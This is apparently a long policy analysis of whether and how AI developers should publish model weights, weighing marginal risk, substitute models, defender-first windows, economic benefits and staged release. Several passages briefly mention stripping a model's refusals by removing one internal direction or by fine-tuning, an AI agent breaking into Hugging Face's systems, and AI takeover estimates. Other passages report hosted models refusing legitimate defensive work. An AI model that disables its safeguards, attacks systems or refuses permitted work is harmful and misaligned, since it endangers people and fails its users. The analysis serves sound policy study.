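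The post acknowledges that adding up developers' risks in this way can overstate the total, since several AI systems might cause the same disaster or share the same flaw. A commenter shows that this overlap can also make a marginal test too lenient. For example, three developers might each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. If the first such AI determines the outcome and has a 90% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is 89%. With only two developers it would be 86%, so the third can say that it adds less than three percentage points.

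Risk does not necessarily accumulate, because defences also improve. If better defences reduce the risk by 2% between releases, twelve releases that each add 3% raise it by about 12% instead of 43%. Multiplying old estimates won't give the total risk, so it has to be measured again.

One remedy is a fixed ceiling on risk, set relative to a particular date rather than to the latest competitor. If risk starts at 100 in the example and the ceiling is 125, the seventh release passes at 123 but the eighth fails at 127, even though it adds no more than the others did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, said in 2025 that fixed standards are clear and consistent but can handicap a careful company when others carry on with weaker safeguards. It also acknowledged that comparing with the current market can lead to "risk creep", and did not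 choose between the two approaches.

The other remedy is to review the cumulative change periodically. For example, the developer could repeat its tests every six months on the strongest models then available, including its own, and compare the results with those from the fixed date. It could then detect a rise even if ten companies had each contributed only a little. A single company can do this review but cannot stop the other nine from adding to the rise, which is why Williams and colleagues think a steady build-up is especially plausible without a regulator or other body monitoring the total.

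A ceiling is harder to apply when a rival has already exceeded it. If a model at 130 is available for download, withholding one at 128 protects very few people. The developer might reasonably publish, but it should still respond to the breach, for example by paying for defences or alerting the government. Similarly, Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that if it lowered its own safeguards because a competitor had none, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

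### Whom does withholding delay?

Developers often argue that someone else will soon release a similar model anyway. Even if they are right, that model may reach some people much sooner than others. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey models this problem mathematically with three groups of people.

Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can get a substitute for the release by stealing weights, training their own model on a hosted model's answers, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign release. Opportunists have little money or skill and misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders, including the many people who maintain software and protect small organisations, often lack the sophisticated adversaries' resources and cannot use illegal methods.

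Each group has a substitute rate, λ, which measures how quickly its members find an adequate alternative if the developer withholds the model. Commey's analysis assumes that a group without a substitute has the same chance of finding one every month, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline case, the rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, a wait of about 13 months, and 0.70 for defenders, a wait of about 17 months. The rate for opportunists is close to zero.

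Publishing the weights gives everyone the capability at once. The capability this has added for a group by a given date is therefore the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by the chance that, without the release, the group would still have had no substitute. The table shows the results if the model is equally useful to all three groups, where 1 is the whole capability.

| Group | Added at three months | Added at one year | Added at two years |
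|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunists | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

At one year, release adds 0.39 of the capability to adversaries and 0.50 to defenders. Most sophisticated adversaries would have found a substitute by then, so the argument that someone else will release a similar model is partly right about them. It does not hold for opportunists, who gain almost the whole capability from the release. A developer worried mainly about foreign intelligence agencies therefore has much less reason to withhold the model than one worried about petty criminals.

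The advantage for defenders could easily shrink or reverse. In Commey's baseline, the model is somewhat more useful for attack (1.10) than for defence (0.95), which brings the one-year figures closer together, at 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If defenders had better access to substitutes than adversaries, release would mostly help adversaries. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, and equal usefulness, it would add 0.82 to adversaries and 0.22 to defenders. Commey chose all these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

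The figure for opportunists also assumes that no one else publishes a comparable, easy-to-use model. If a rival does so in five months, roughly the recent lag in hacking ability, adversaries, defenders and opportunists can all download the substitute on the same day. Withholding then delays all three groups by five months, and the developer has to ask what defenders could accomplish in that time. Commey's model cannot represent this case because it assumes that each group finds its substitute independently.

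### How much harm a delay prevents

Commey also gives a way to calculate the share of the adversaries' harm that would happen even if the developer never released the model. In a simplified version of Commey's model, adversaries do a constant amount of harm each year once they have the capability, and this share is λ/(λ + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future harm counts for less. With Commey's values of λ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.35, the share is 0.95/1.30, or 73%, so withholding the release prevents only 27% of this harm.

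A discount rate of 35% is very high, and a lower one makes withholding look even less effective. At 5%, a one-year delay leaves about 95% of the adversaries' discounted harm in place, because it removes only one year from a long series and the later years count for more when the rate is low. This doesn't hold if defenders use the delay to make themselves permanently safer.

The same calculation gives the rate λ at which substitutes must arrive for open release to be better than controlled access. Suppose that if adversaries had no other way to get the capability, open release would be worse overall by 60% of the harm they would do with it. Release becomes the better choice once more than 60% of that harm would happen anyway. At Commey's discount rate, this happens when λ exceeds 0.35 × 0.6/0.4, or 0.525 a year, which means an average wait of just under two years for a substitute.

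There may be no rate of finding substitutes at which the better choice changes. Withholding is better if opportunists would do enough damage, no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, and release is better if open access brings large enough benefits, even if those adversaries would never find one.

### The chance that a defender-first window works

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders before publishing the weights. This head start helps only if the defenders put protections in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. Finding a flaw and writing a patch don't protect the machines at risk until the patch is running on them.

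Let μ be the rate at which a selected defender finishes this work, so that the average time is 1/μ years, and let τ be the length of the window. The chance that the defender finishes at about time t is proportional to μe^(−μt). The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole window, from 0 to τ, gives the chance of success:

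μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defender would beat the adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. Suppose defenders take half a year on average, so μ = 2, and λ is Commey's 0.95. With a window of half a year, the first part is 2/2.95, or 0.68, and the second is 1 − e^(−1.475), or 0.77. Multiplying them gives the defender about a 52% chance of success.

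The window fails in the other 48% of cases. In 25% of all cases, adversaries find a substitute first, and in 23%, the weights become public before either side has finished. A longer window helps only with the second problem.

| Window | Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 6 months | 13 months | 52% |
| One year | 6 months | 13 months | 64% |
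| No public release | 6 months | 13 months | 68% |
| Half a year | 3 months | 13 months | 74% |
| Half a year | 6 months | 5 months | 40% |

Doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance from 52% to 74%, while doubling the length of the window raises it only to 64% and makes everyone else wait another six months. A developer planning a window should therefore consider paying for engineers to test and install patches before considering a longer delay. In Commey's extreme example, defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year window then works only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would barely improve on that.

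The 52% applies to one typical defender, but a country has thousands, with different software and staff. The formula also leaves out faulty patches and the possibility that a selected defender may leak the model. It counts only protection that arrives before the adversaries do, although a hospital that installs a patch a week late is still safer for it. The choice of recipients matters as much as the dates, because giving early access only to large technology companies does little to protect a hospital running old software.

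### Why no policy wins everywhere

Commey compares four policies. The developer can keep the model under controlled access, give defenders access first and then publish, publish at once with default safeguards, or publish with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score is its benefits minus its expected harm, with later years discounted. A further deduction covers losses from being unable to recall the weights. Harm grows more than proportionally with the adversaries' lead over defenders.

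In the baseline case, the defender-first window does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and minimally restricted release does worst. The best window is 1.72 years, but that is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and he warns against treating it as a recommendation. He then recalculated the result for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Where it tends to do best | Share of combinations in which it is best |
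|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Opportunists do severe damage and adversaries find substitutes slowly | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | Misuse is fairly high, but many defenders need the model eventually | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | Misuse is moderate, especially if adversaries find substitutes quickly | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Misuse is very low, so safeguards mostly obstruct legitimate users | 6.8% |

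These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. When he widened the ranges, controlled access rose to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. No policy is best in every case because each protects against a different problem. Controlled access limits opportunists but also leaves out many defenders, and open weights admit more of both. Delaying a release to give defenders a window is worthwhile only if they use it.

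The benefits of openness affect the result more than the adversaries' substitute rate, on which the argument about other people's releases depends. Controlled access is best in 31.5% of combinations where those benefits are at the bottom of their range and 6.5% where they are at the top. The change is smaller for the substitute rate, from 25.3% where adversaries are slowest to 12.9% where they are fastest. Two advisers who agree about substitutes can therefore still disagree about publishing because they value wider access differently.

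The results for open weights with safeguards depend on the debatable assumption that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though a skilled user can remove them. The baseline case also assumes that safeguards reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%. Deterrence may be weaker in practice, because an opportunist who cannot retrain a model can look for a copy with the safeguards already removed, and people have posted thousands of these. If deterrence is weak, safeguarded release has much the same effect as minimally restricted release, which did worst in the baseline case.

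### What a developer can measure

Release dates, test scores and prices are fairly easy to observe. Commey cites AISI's estimates that, at advertised prices, a long attempt on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures show that the models are cheap to run, but not how long any particular group would take to find and start using a substitute. A university hospital might need a year to get approval for a model that a criminal can start using in an afternoon.

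Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. Three are how long sophisticated actors need to find a substitute, how long defenders need to find one legally and at what cost, and how long it takes to get from having a model to running the protection. The other three are how many attackers would depend on an easy public release and how harmful they would be, how much wider participation would add to defence, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work.

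A developer could measure some of these itself by asking early recipients to record when they received the model, when they had a working patch and when they installed the patch. It can also have security teams send real defensive tasks to hosted models and count the refusals. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into some of its systems. Its staff first tried using hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused requests that contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen, but the incident shows that in an emergency, a hosted model with a high score may not be an adequate substitute for a model that defenders can run themselves.

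The number of would-be opportunists is much harder to estimate. Abuse on a hosted service gives a rough indication, but it doesn't count people who stay away because the developer can see what they do. The developer may have to try a low and a high estimate and check whether the best policy changes.

### What the model leaves out

Commey treats a substitute as either adequate or not, but real substitutes are often partial. An existing AI model may be good enough to find software flaws but too weak to carry out an attack on its own, so the developer needs a separate estimate for each dangerous ability. Commey's model also leaves out how attackers learn from defenders' work. For example, a published patch can reveal the flaw it repairs to attackers, who can then exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. The model includes rare catastrophes only as an average loss, so the developer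 still has to decide whether averaging them is acceptable.

The model also treats the substitute rates as fixed, when developers partly determine them. If five companies each publish a model because they expect the other four to do so, all five forecasts come true. Each release then becomes part of the next company's baseline, as in the example of the twelve releases. A developer with a clear lead should therefore give the argument from substitutes less weight, because its own decision may determine when others get the capability. The argument is much stronger for a developer whose model is the fifth of its kind, if it has tested the other four and found that they can do the same things.

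## Estimating what openness adds, and for whom

The gain from openness is what people get from a model's published weights beyond what they would get if the developer only hosted it. This gain is easy to overstate, because most of the benefits of a published model would exist with hosting alone. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a proof, for example, gets the same answer whether or not the weights are published.

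Suppose a model would be worth $500 million a year to its users as a hosted service and $560 million if the developer also published the weights. Openness then adds $60 million a year. If half of that gain would go to people who could do just as well with an existing open model, this release adds $30 million. The developer should compare the $30 million with the marginal risk, since both measure what the release changes.

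### Prices and competition

Any company with suitable machines can host an open-weight model, so hosts compete on price. In 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many hosts, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models on OpenRouter cost $0.23 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and closed ones $1.86. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science, yet closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took 96% of the revenue.

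Nagle and Yue then estimated how much users could have saved. For each closed model in each of 14 weeks, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a standard test, and assumed that all the closed model's traffic moved to it. Total spending would have fallen by 70.6% in the median case. They applied this percentage to the whole market for such services, which they estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025 from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies. This gave $24.8 billion a year in unrealised savings, or between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion under other assumptions.

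Their estimate of what open models were already saving people is far smaller. If open models had disappeared and each user had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, spending would have risen by 1.0–3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market. Relatively few people used open models, and many of those who did could have switched to a cheap closed one.

Nagle and Yue's data covered roughly 1% of the market or less. It left out chatbot subscriptions, fine-tuned models and models run on private machines, so it missed some of the uses for which open weights matter most. The $24.8 billion estimate may also be too high, because users can have good reasons to pay more, such as getting better reliability or legal recourse, or avoiding the work of adapting their software to another model. Some of them could also have saved money by moving to a newer closed model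 instead of an open one.

A board that counts everyone's gains and losses should also consider that a lower price is partly a transfer from sellers to buyers. If a company pays $0.5 million for an open model instead of $2 million for a closed one, and each takes $0.4 million of computing to run, the company gains $1.5 million and the sellers together lose the same amount. Society would gain only if the open model took less computing or the lower price led to new uses.

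Users have since moved towards open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at Italy's central bank, estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, although their traffic grew nearly 40-fold. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that demand responds only weakly to price. Users still choose closed models for high-value work and use open ones for large volumes of lower-value work.

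It is hard to tell how much of the general fall in prices is due to open weights. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds the clearest break in the price trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek began selling an open-weight model at $0.14 per million tokens. But OpenAI also lowered its prices that month with GPT-4o, a closed model, and Du's trend rests on only about 60 price records. DeepSeek's own hosted service was cheap enough that it would have put pressure on rivals to cut prices even if the company had kept the weights private.

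The savings are smaller for the largest models. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model's advertised prices were 40–50% below those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less, according to Taboga, and it was the slowest of the six models compared. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days because it didn't have enough computing capacity.

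### Adaptation, privacy and offline use

Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model, but the host decides which methods and data to allow. People who have the weights can train the model however they like and run it where there is no internet connection or where the law forbids sending records to an outside company. Tse and colleagues list these benefits without estimating their size.

Download records show that adaptation is common. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models made up 21% of downloads from Hugging Face, and models given further pretraining made up another 16%. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier.

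These download counts are a rough measure of how much people use a model. Automated software may download the same small model thousands of times, and a company that downloads a model once may serve millions of customers with it. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on modest hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* calls it impractical to run locally. A developer with a model that large should not expect people to use it as they would a small one. The developer might do more for privacy and offline use by publishing a smaller version.

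The best recent evidence from companies comes from a seven-month investigation by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) examines the use of Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs found that American businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

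Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the models' developers, so figures for spending on AI models can miss most of this use.

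Airbnb's case also shows that the gain from openness depends on how much users trust the developer. An American company may be unwilling to send customers' messages to a service in China, so Qwen might be worth nothing to it if Alibaba only hosted the model. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. If an American developer's customers already trust it, publishing its weights adds less for them, though it may add more for customers abroad.

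Cautious customers want more than privacy. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, and a downloaded file provides neither. They can hire another company to host the model under contract, but then they again depend on an outside service.

### Safety research and defence

Outside researchers can prompt a hosted model, but they usually can't examine its internal calculations or retrain it freely. They need to do so to learn, for example, how a model represents a lie or whether a safety method survives further training. With the weights, they can do both, and they can repeat an experiment on the same model years later.

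Scientists already use open models heavily. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers and found 157,446 whose authors had used a language model in their research. The software that distinguished actual use from passing mentions was about 89% accurate. Among papers that relied on a single model family, the share using an open-weight one reached 44% in 2026.

Most of the recent growth came from Chinese models, while use of the Western Llama and Mistral families declined. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open model. Dunivin therefore warns against reading the increase as a general move towards open science, since price, performance and availability also influence the choice. The count also doesn't measure how many of these researchers needed the weights. For example, someone who uses Qwen to sort survey answers could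 often do the same work through a hosted service.

To estimate what open weights would add to safety research, a developer can list the experiments that need the model's weights and check whether an existing open model would do. A new model adds most if it behaves in ways older ones don't. The developer should also compare publishing the weights with giving selected researchers full access on its own servers, which would produce much of the same knowledge without giving the weights to everyone.

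Open weights help defenders when hosted models refuse their requests, as Hugging Face found during its break-in, and when defenders cannot send sensitive evidence to an outside company. They also help attackers in the same ways. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an intruder breached several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026 with a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A host could provide part of the defensive benefit by giving verified defenders a version with fewer refusals, but defenders would have to get approval before an emergency.

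### Dependence and the division of the gains

Users keep the weights they download, but they may come to rely on the developer for the next version. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to ask how much of what they learn in adapting one model would carry over to another. If most of it would, a company can switch suppliers fairly easily.

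Many users also depend on the same few models. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and otherwise adapted models on Hugging Face rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used base model can cause related failures in many products at once. A strong new family of open models could reduce this dependence even if it were no cheaper than Qwen, while another adaptation of Qwen would not.

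Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. They fear that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that Chinese developers will tighten their terms once companies rely on the models. Some of their argument is a forecast, and part of the evidence is classified. The investigation shows that the models are useful to large American firms, but it covers only three companies, which is too few to establish how common such dependence is.

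The chairs object more to the models' Chinese origin than to their open weights. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include both an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. If an American developer published a model as good as Qwen, Airbnb might save little money by switching to it. The main benefit would be lower security risk, and how much lower would depend on whether the chairs are right about that risk.

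Large firms get much of the direct gain. Taboga notes that turning weights into a working service takes processors, specialist staff and monitoring, which only a minority of AI customers have. Smaller firms can still benefit through independent hosts, whose competition keeps prices down. Taboga expects open models to shift profits from companies that sell access to models to companies that sell the computing, software and support around them, rather than to remove those profits. A developer that publishes weights to help small organisations should count how many of them could use the weights or would pay less for hosting, because total downloads don't measure this.

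*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness to the developer itself are less than half its immediate costs, so companies that publish must be counting on later gains. For Nvidia, these may come from selling more chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese open models, which it says rely partly on theft from American ones, undermine the return on roughly $700 billion of American investment this year. If open models' low prices did reduce investment in better models, today's savings would overstate the long-run benefit. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, so demand for computing has not yet fallen.

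### Greenblatt's calculation

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), is one of the few attempts to weigh these benefits against deaths. Greenblatt considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and compares a world where developers publish the weights of such models with one where they only host them, behind good safeguards.

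He estimates that publication would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of these come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, but 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000. To reach 100,000, "somewhat more than 0.1%" would have to mean about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill far more than 30 million people. The second is possible, because he expects a few extreme disasters to account for much of the harm.

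For comparison, a reader commented on the post that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of about 0.029% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023, which would be 2.4 million people a year today. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year would raise that by about 4%.

He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage from pandemics, so 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. He says ordinary benefits would have to raise GDP by 0.1–1% to match this, which implies he means world GDP, about $100 trillion. For the United States alone, with a GDP of about $30 trillion, the increase would have to be 0.3–3%. The benefits must also be additional to those of hosting the same models, and he doubts they are that large.

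The savings estimates support his doubt. Nagle and Yue's estimate of $24.8 billion is about a quarter of the lowest figure, $100 billion, and users had realised at most $1.23 billion of savings. The true benefit is probably larger, because the market has grown a great deal since 2025 and nobody has put a value on adaptation, privacy or research. But it would have to be about 80 times the realised savings to reach $100 billion.

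The table shows how the required benefit changes with Greenblatt's inputs. His figures are for all open models together, but a single developer decides only about its own, so the last row assumes that existing open models already cause nine-tenths of the danger.

| Assumption | Expected deaths a year | Ordinary benefit needed to match them |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's estimate | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
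| The added chance of a pandemic is 0.1% | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion |
| The chance is 0.33%, but the pandemic kills 100 million | 330,000 | $330 billion to $3.3 trillion |
| Removing virology from the training data cuts the risk to a third | 33,000 | $33 billion to $330 billion |
| Existing open models already cause 90% of the danger | 10,000 | $10 billion to $100 billion |

If we count only ordinary benefits, publishing the first such model looks harmful under all of the assumptions about deaths. A later release could be justified if it added very little danger, but its benefits would also be smaller because people could already use the earlier models.

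### Counting larger risks

Greenblatt still thinks that publishing models at this level probably does more good than harm. He puts the chance that AI systems will eventually take over at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights could reduce that danger by helping safety researchers outside AI companies and by making the public and governments more aware of what AI can do.

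He doesn't estimate the size of the reduction, but the break-even point follows from his figures. Twenty percent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of open release would have to reduce that total by one part in 16,000, which means lowering the risk from 20% to 19.9988%. Nobody could measure an effect that small. If open release instead raised the risk by the same amount, for example by helping outsiders build more powerful AI, it would add another 100,000 expected deaths to the first 100,000. The conclusion depends on whether open weights make a takeover slightly more or less likely.

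Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how dangerous the future is. Someone who expects AI to kill 0.2% of humanity on average, instead of 20%, would need a reduction in that risk of about one part in 160 each year, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt says the trade probably wouldn't be worthwhile if governments and companies were going to handle later risks competently. The benefit would also be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

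More capable models would change his answer as well. He thinks open release will probably be harmful once models can speed up progress in AI methods by about 50%, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. The case for release would also be much weaker if models could greatly speed up research on biological weapons.

Greenblatt declines to campaign for release because it would mean accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He also thinks people who worry mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against release at this level of capability. He would prefer that they press companies to keep their safety promises, test their models properly and filter virology out of the training data, and that they support stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

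### Objections to the trade

One objection is that the possible benefit is so large that almost any claimed effect would outweigh the harm. If a one-in-16,000 reduction in risk justifies 100,000 deaths, a developer could defend nearly anything by connecting it to AI safety. A board can guard against this by asking which experiments the weights would allow, who would run them and what AI companies would do differently as a result. Without answers, the board has no more reason to assume that releasing the weights would slightly reduce the risk than that it would slightly increase it.

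But uncertainty alone is a poor reason to leave out the benefit. Counting it as zero is also a guess, and the deaths are uncertain too. At an added chance of 0.33% a year, most decades would pass without an extra pandemic, and Greenblatt says his estimate depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. Still, people understand fairly well how a pandemic kills, but much less well how one more open model would prevent an AI takeover.

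Another objection is that the developer, which may profit from the release, would be deciding for people who might die in a pandemic and have not agreed to the risk. Greenblatt accepts much of this, and would regard publishing such a model as "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, made the decision.

The developer may also be able to get much of the benefit more safely by giving outside safety researchers access to the weights on secure machines and letting them retrain the model freely and publish demonstrations of what it can do. Only the benefits that such access can't provide can justify public release. Public release would still add some benefit, because researchers who need the developer's permission may be slower to criticise it, and the developer may turn away the people most likely to find something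 embarrassing.

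## Choosing the form and pace of release

After testing its model, comparing it with existing ones and estimating what openness would add, a developer can keep the model in-house, publish its weights or choose one of several forms of access in between. Each step toward publishing the weights gives outsiders more access and leaves the developer with less control. The developer can stop at any step and decide how fast to move to the next.

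### The steps between closed and open

| Step | What people gain | What control the developer gives up | What it can learn before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | Time to repair flaws before attackers have the model | Very little, since it knows every user | Which flaws the model finds, and how fast defenders fix them |
| Monitored public service | Anyone can use the model | It no longer knows most users, and rivals can train on the answers | How people misuse the model, and how much of this monitoring catches |
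| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers can adapt the model to their own work | Customers can weaken its refusals | Whether outsiders can make it more dangerous than in-house tests did |
| Vetted access to weights | Researchers can examine and change the model's internals | Copies may leave its servers | How the safeguards fail |
| Full publication | Private, offline and permanent use | All technical control | How strangers modify the model, when it is too late to reverse the decision |

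Giving the model to selected defenders first resembles a custom in computer security, as Thinking Machines points out. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a patch before announcing it. But a release to a small group reveals little about rare problems. If n users cause no serious incident, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. If 1,000 defenders cause none, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 incidents among 10 million members of the public. If 100,000 users cause none, that upper limit falls to 300 incidents. These estimates assume that early users resemble later ones, but developers choose defenders because they are unlike the criminals who might use the model after a wider release.

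A monitored public service fills part of this gap, because it admits people the developer would never have picked.

Under hosted fine-tuning, customers retrain a model without receiving its weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, in which customers choose the data and the training method. The company says this provides most of the benefits of openness, but customers can't use the model offline or keep it if the service closes. Fine-tuning has defensive uses. For example, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. But customers can also train away a model's refusals, and Tse and colleagues warn that this happens with hosted models too. The provider of a hosted model can at least see this and close the customer's account.

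Researchers need a model's weights to make some discoveries. By studying open models, they found that removing a single direction from a model's internal activity can stop it from refusing requests, and that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A developer can let vetted researchers do such work on the developer's machines or let them download a copy of the weights. Downloads are much riskier because any copy could leak. If each of ten organisations has a 1% chance a year of losing its copy, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is about 10%. With fifty organisations, it is about 40%.

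The order of the steps can change. A developer might give safety researchers the weights before it opens a public service, and it might never publish the weights. Thinking Machines says its release stages don't automatically end with open weights.

### The most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines proposes that a developer moving through these steps should always pick "the most open option the evidence supports" and use what it learns from each release to decide on the next. Access should widen only when the evidence supports it, the company adds, so a developer without evidence stays where it is. The company also wants the stages to move quickly, because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date.

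The company acknowledges that this standard is not yet complete. It has not specified what evidence should justify the next step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should halt progress, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It plans to publish access criteria and stop conditions later.

A developer can fill some of these gaps with a decision rule. For a developer maximizing expected value with the payoffs used earlier, "the evidence supports publishing" would mean that tests have brought the estimated chance of severe effects below about 7%. Different payoffs or a more cautious rule would give a different limit.

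Another weakness of the rule is that the most open acceptable option isn't always the best one. Suppose publishing a model would add $60 million a year in benefits and $25 million in expected harm, for a net gain of $35 million. Hosted fine-tuning would add $45 million in benefits and $5 million in expected harm, for a net gain of $40 million. The evidence supports publishing because it does more good than harm, but the developer should stop at fine-tuning. Before each step, a developer should therefore ask whether it would increase the net gain, as well as whether it would be safe.

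### Three zones

In a framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if its risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards or retrained it to cause harm. The developer can publish the weights of such a model with documentation and ordinary safety practices, and should watch for reports of harm afterwards.

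In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer can stage the release, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, or host the model while deciding whether to publish it. A model enters the red zone when it crosses a "red line", an outcome deemed unacceptable under the framework. The developer then suspends and reassesses the release. If a published model turns out to be in the red zone, only outside defences can help.

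The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced actor could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model can move from yellow to green as defences improve. But published weights become available everywhere at once, and stronger hospital networks in one country don't protect hospitals in another. A developer should therefore judge resilience by the places least able to cope.

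The framework relies on an overall judgement and sets no numerical boundary between zones, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. *Beyond the Binary* already described this problem in the industry in 2025, when one company could freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

DeepSeek's new policy, announced on 3 December, is easier to check. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (刘, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the company compares each model with existing ones and gives it a level in each area of risk. An L1 model is weaker than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish it after safety tests. An L2 model is at least as strong as the best open-weight model but weaker than the best hosted ones, so it needs further analysis, strict safeguards and special approval. An L3 model matches or exceeds the best hosted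 models, and DeepSeek will publish it only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

An outsider with the test scores could roughly verify these levels. However, the boundary between L1 and L2 rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger model, so a model could drop from L2 to L1 after a rival's release without becoming any safer. Small increases could then accumulate, as in the earlier example of twelve releases, unless the red lines stay fixed.

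### What staged releases have achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to prepare defences before the public had the model. The benefit depended on how quickly they could develop and install patches. Within about five months, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and a defender who needs six months on average has only about a 57% chance of finishing in five.

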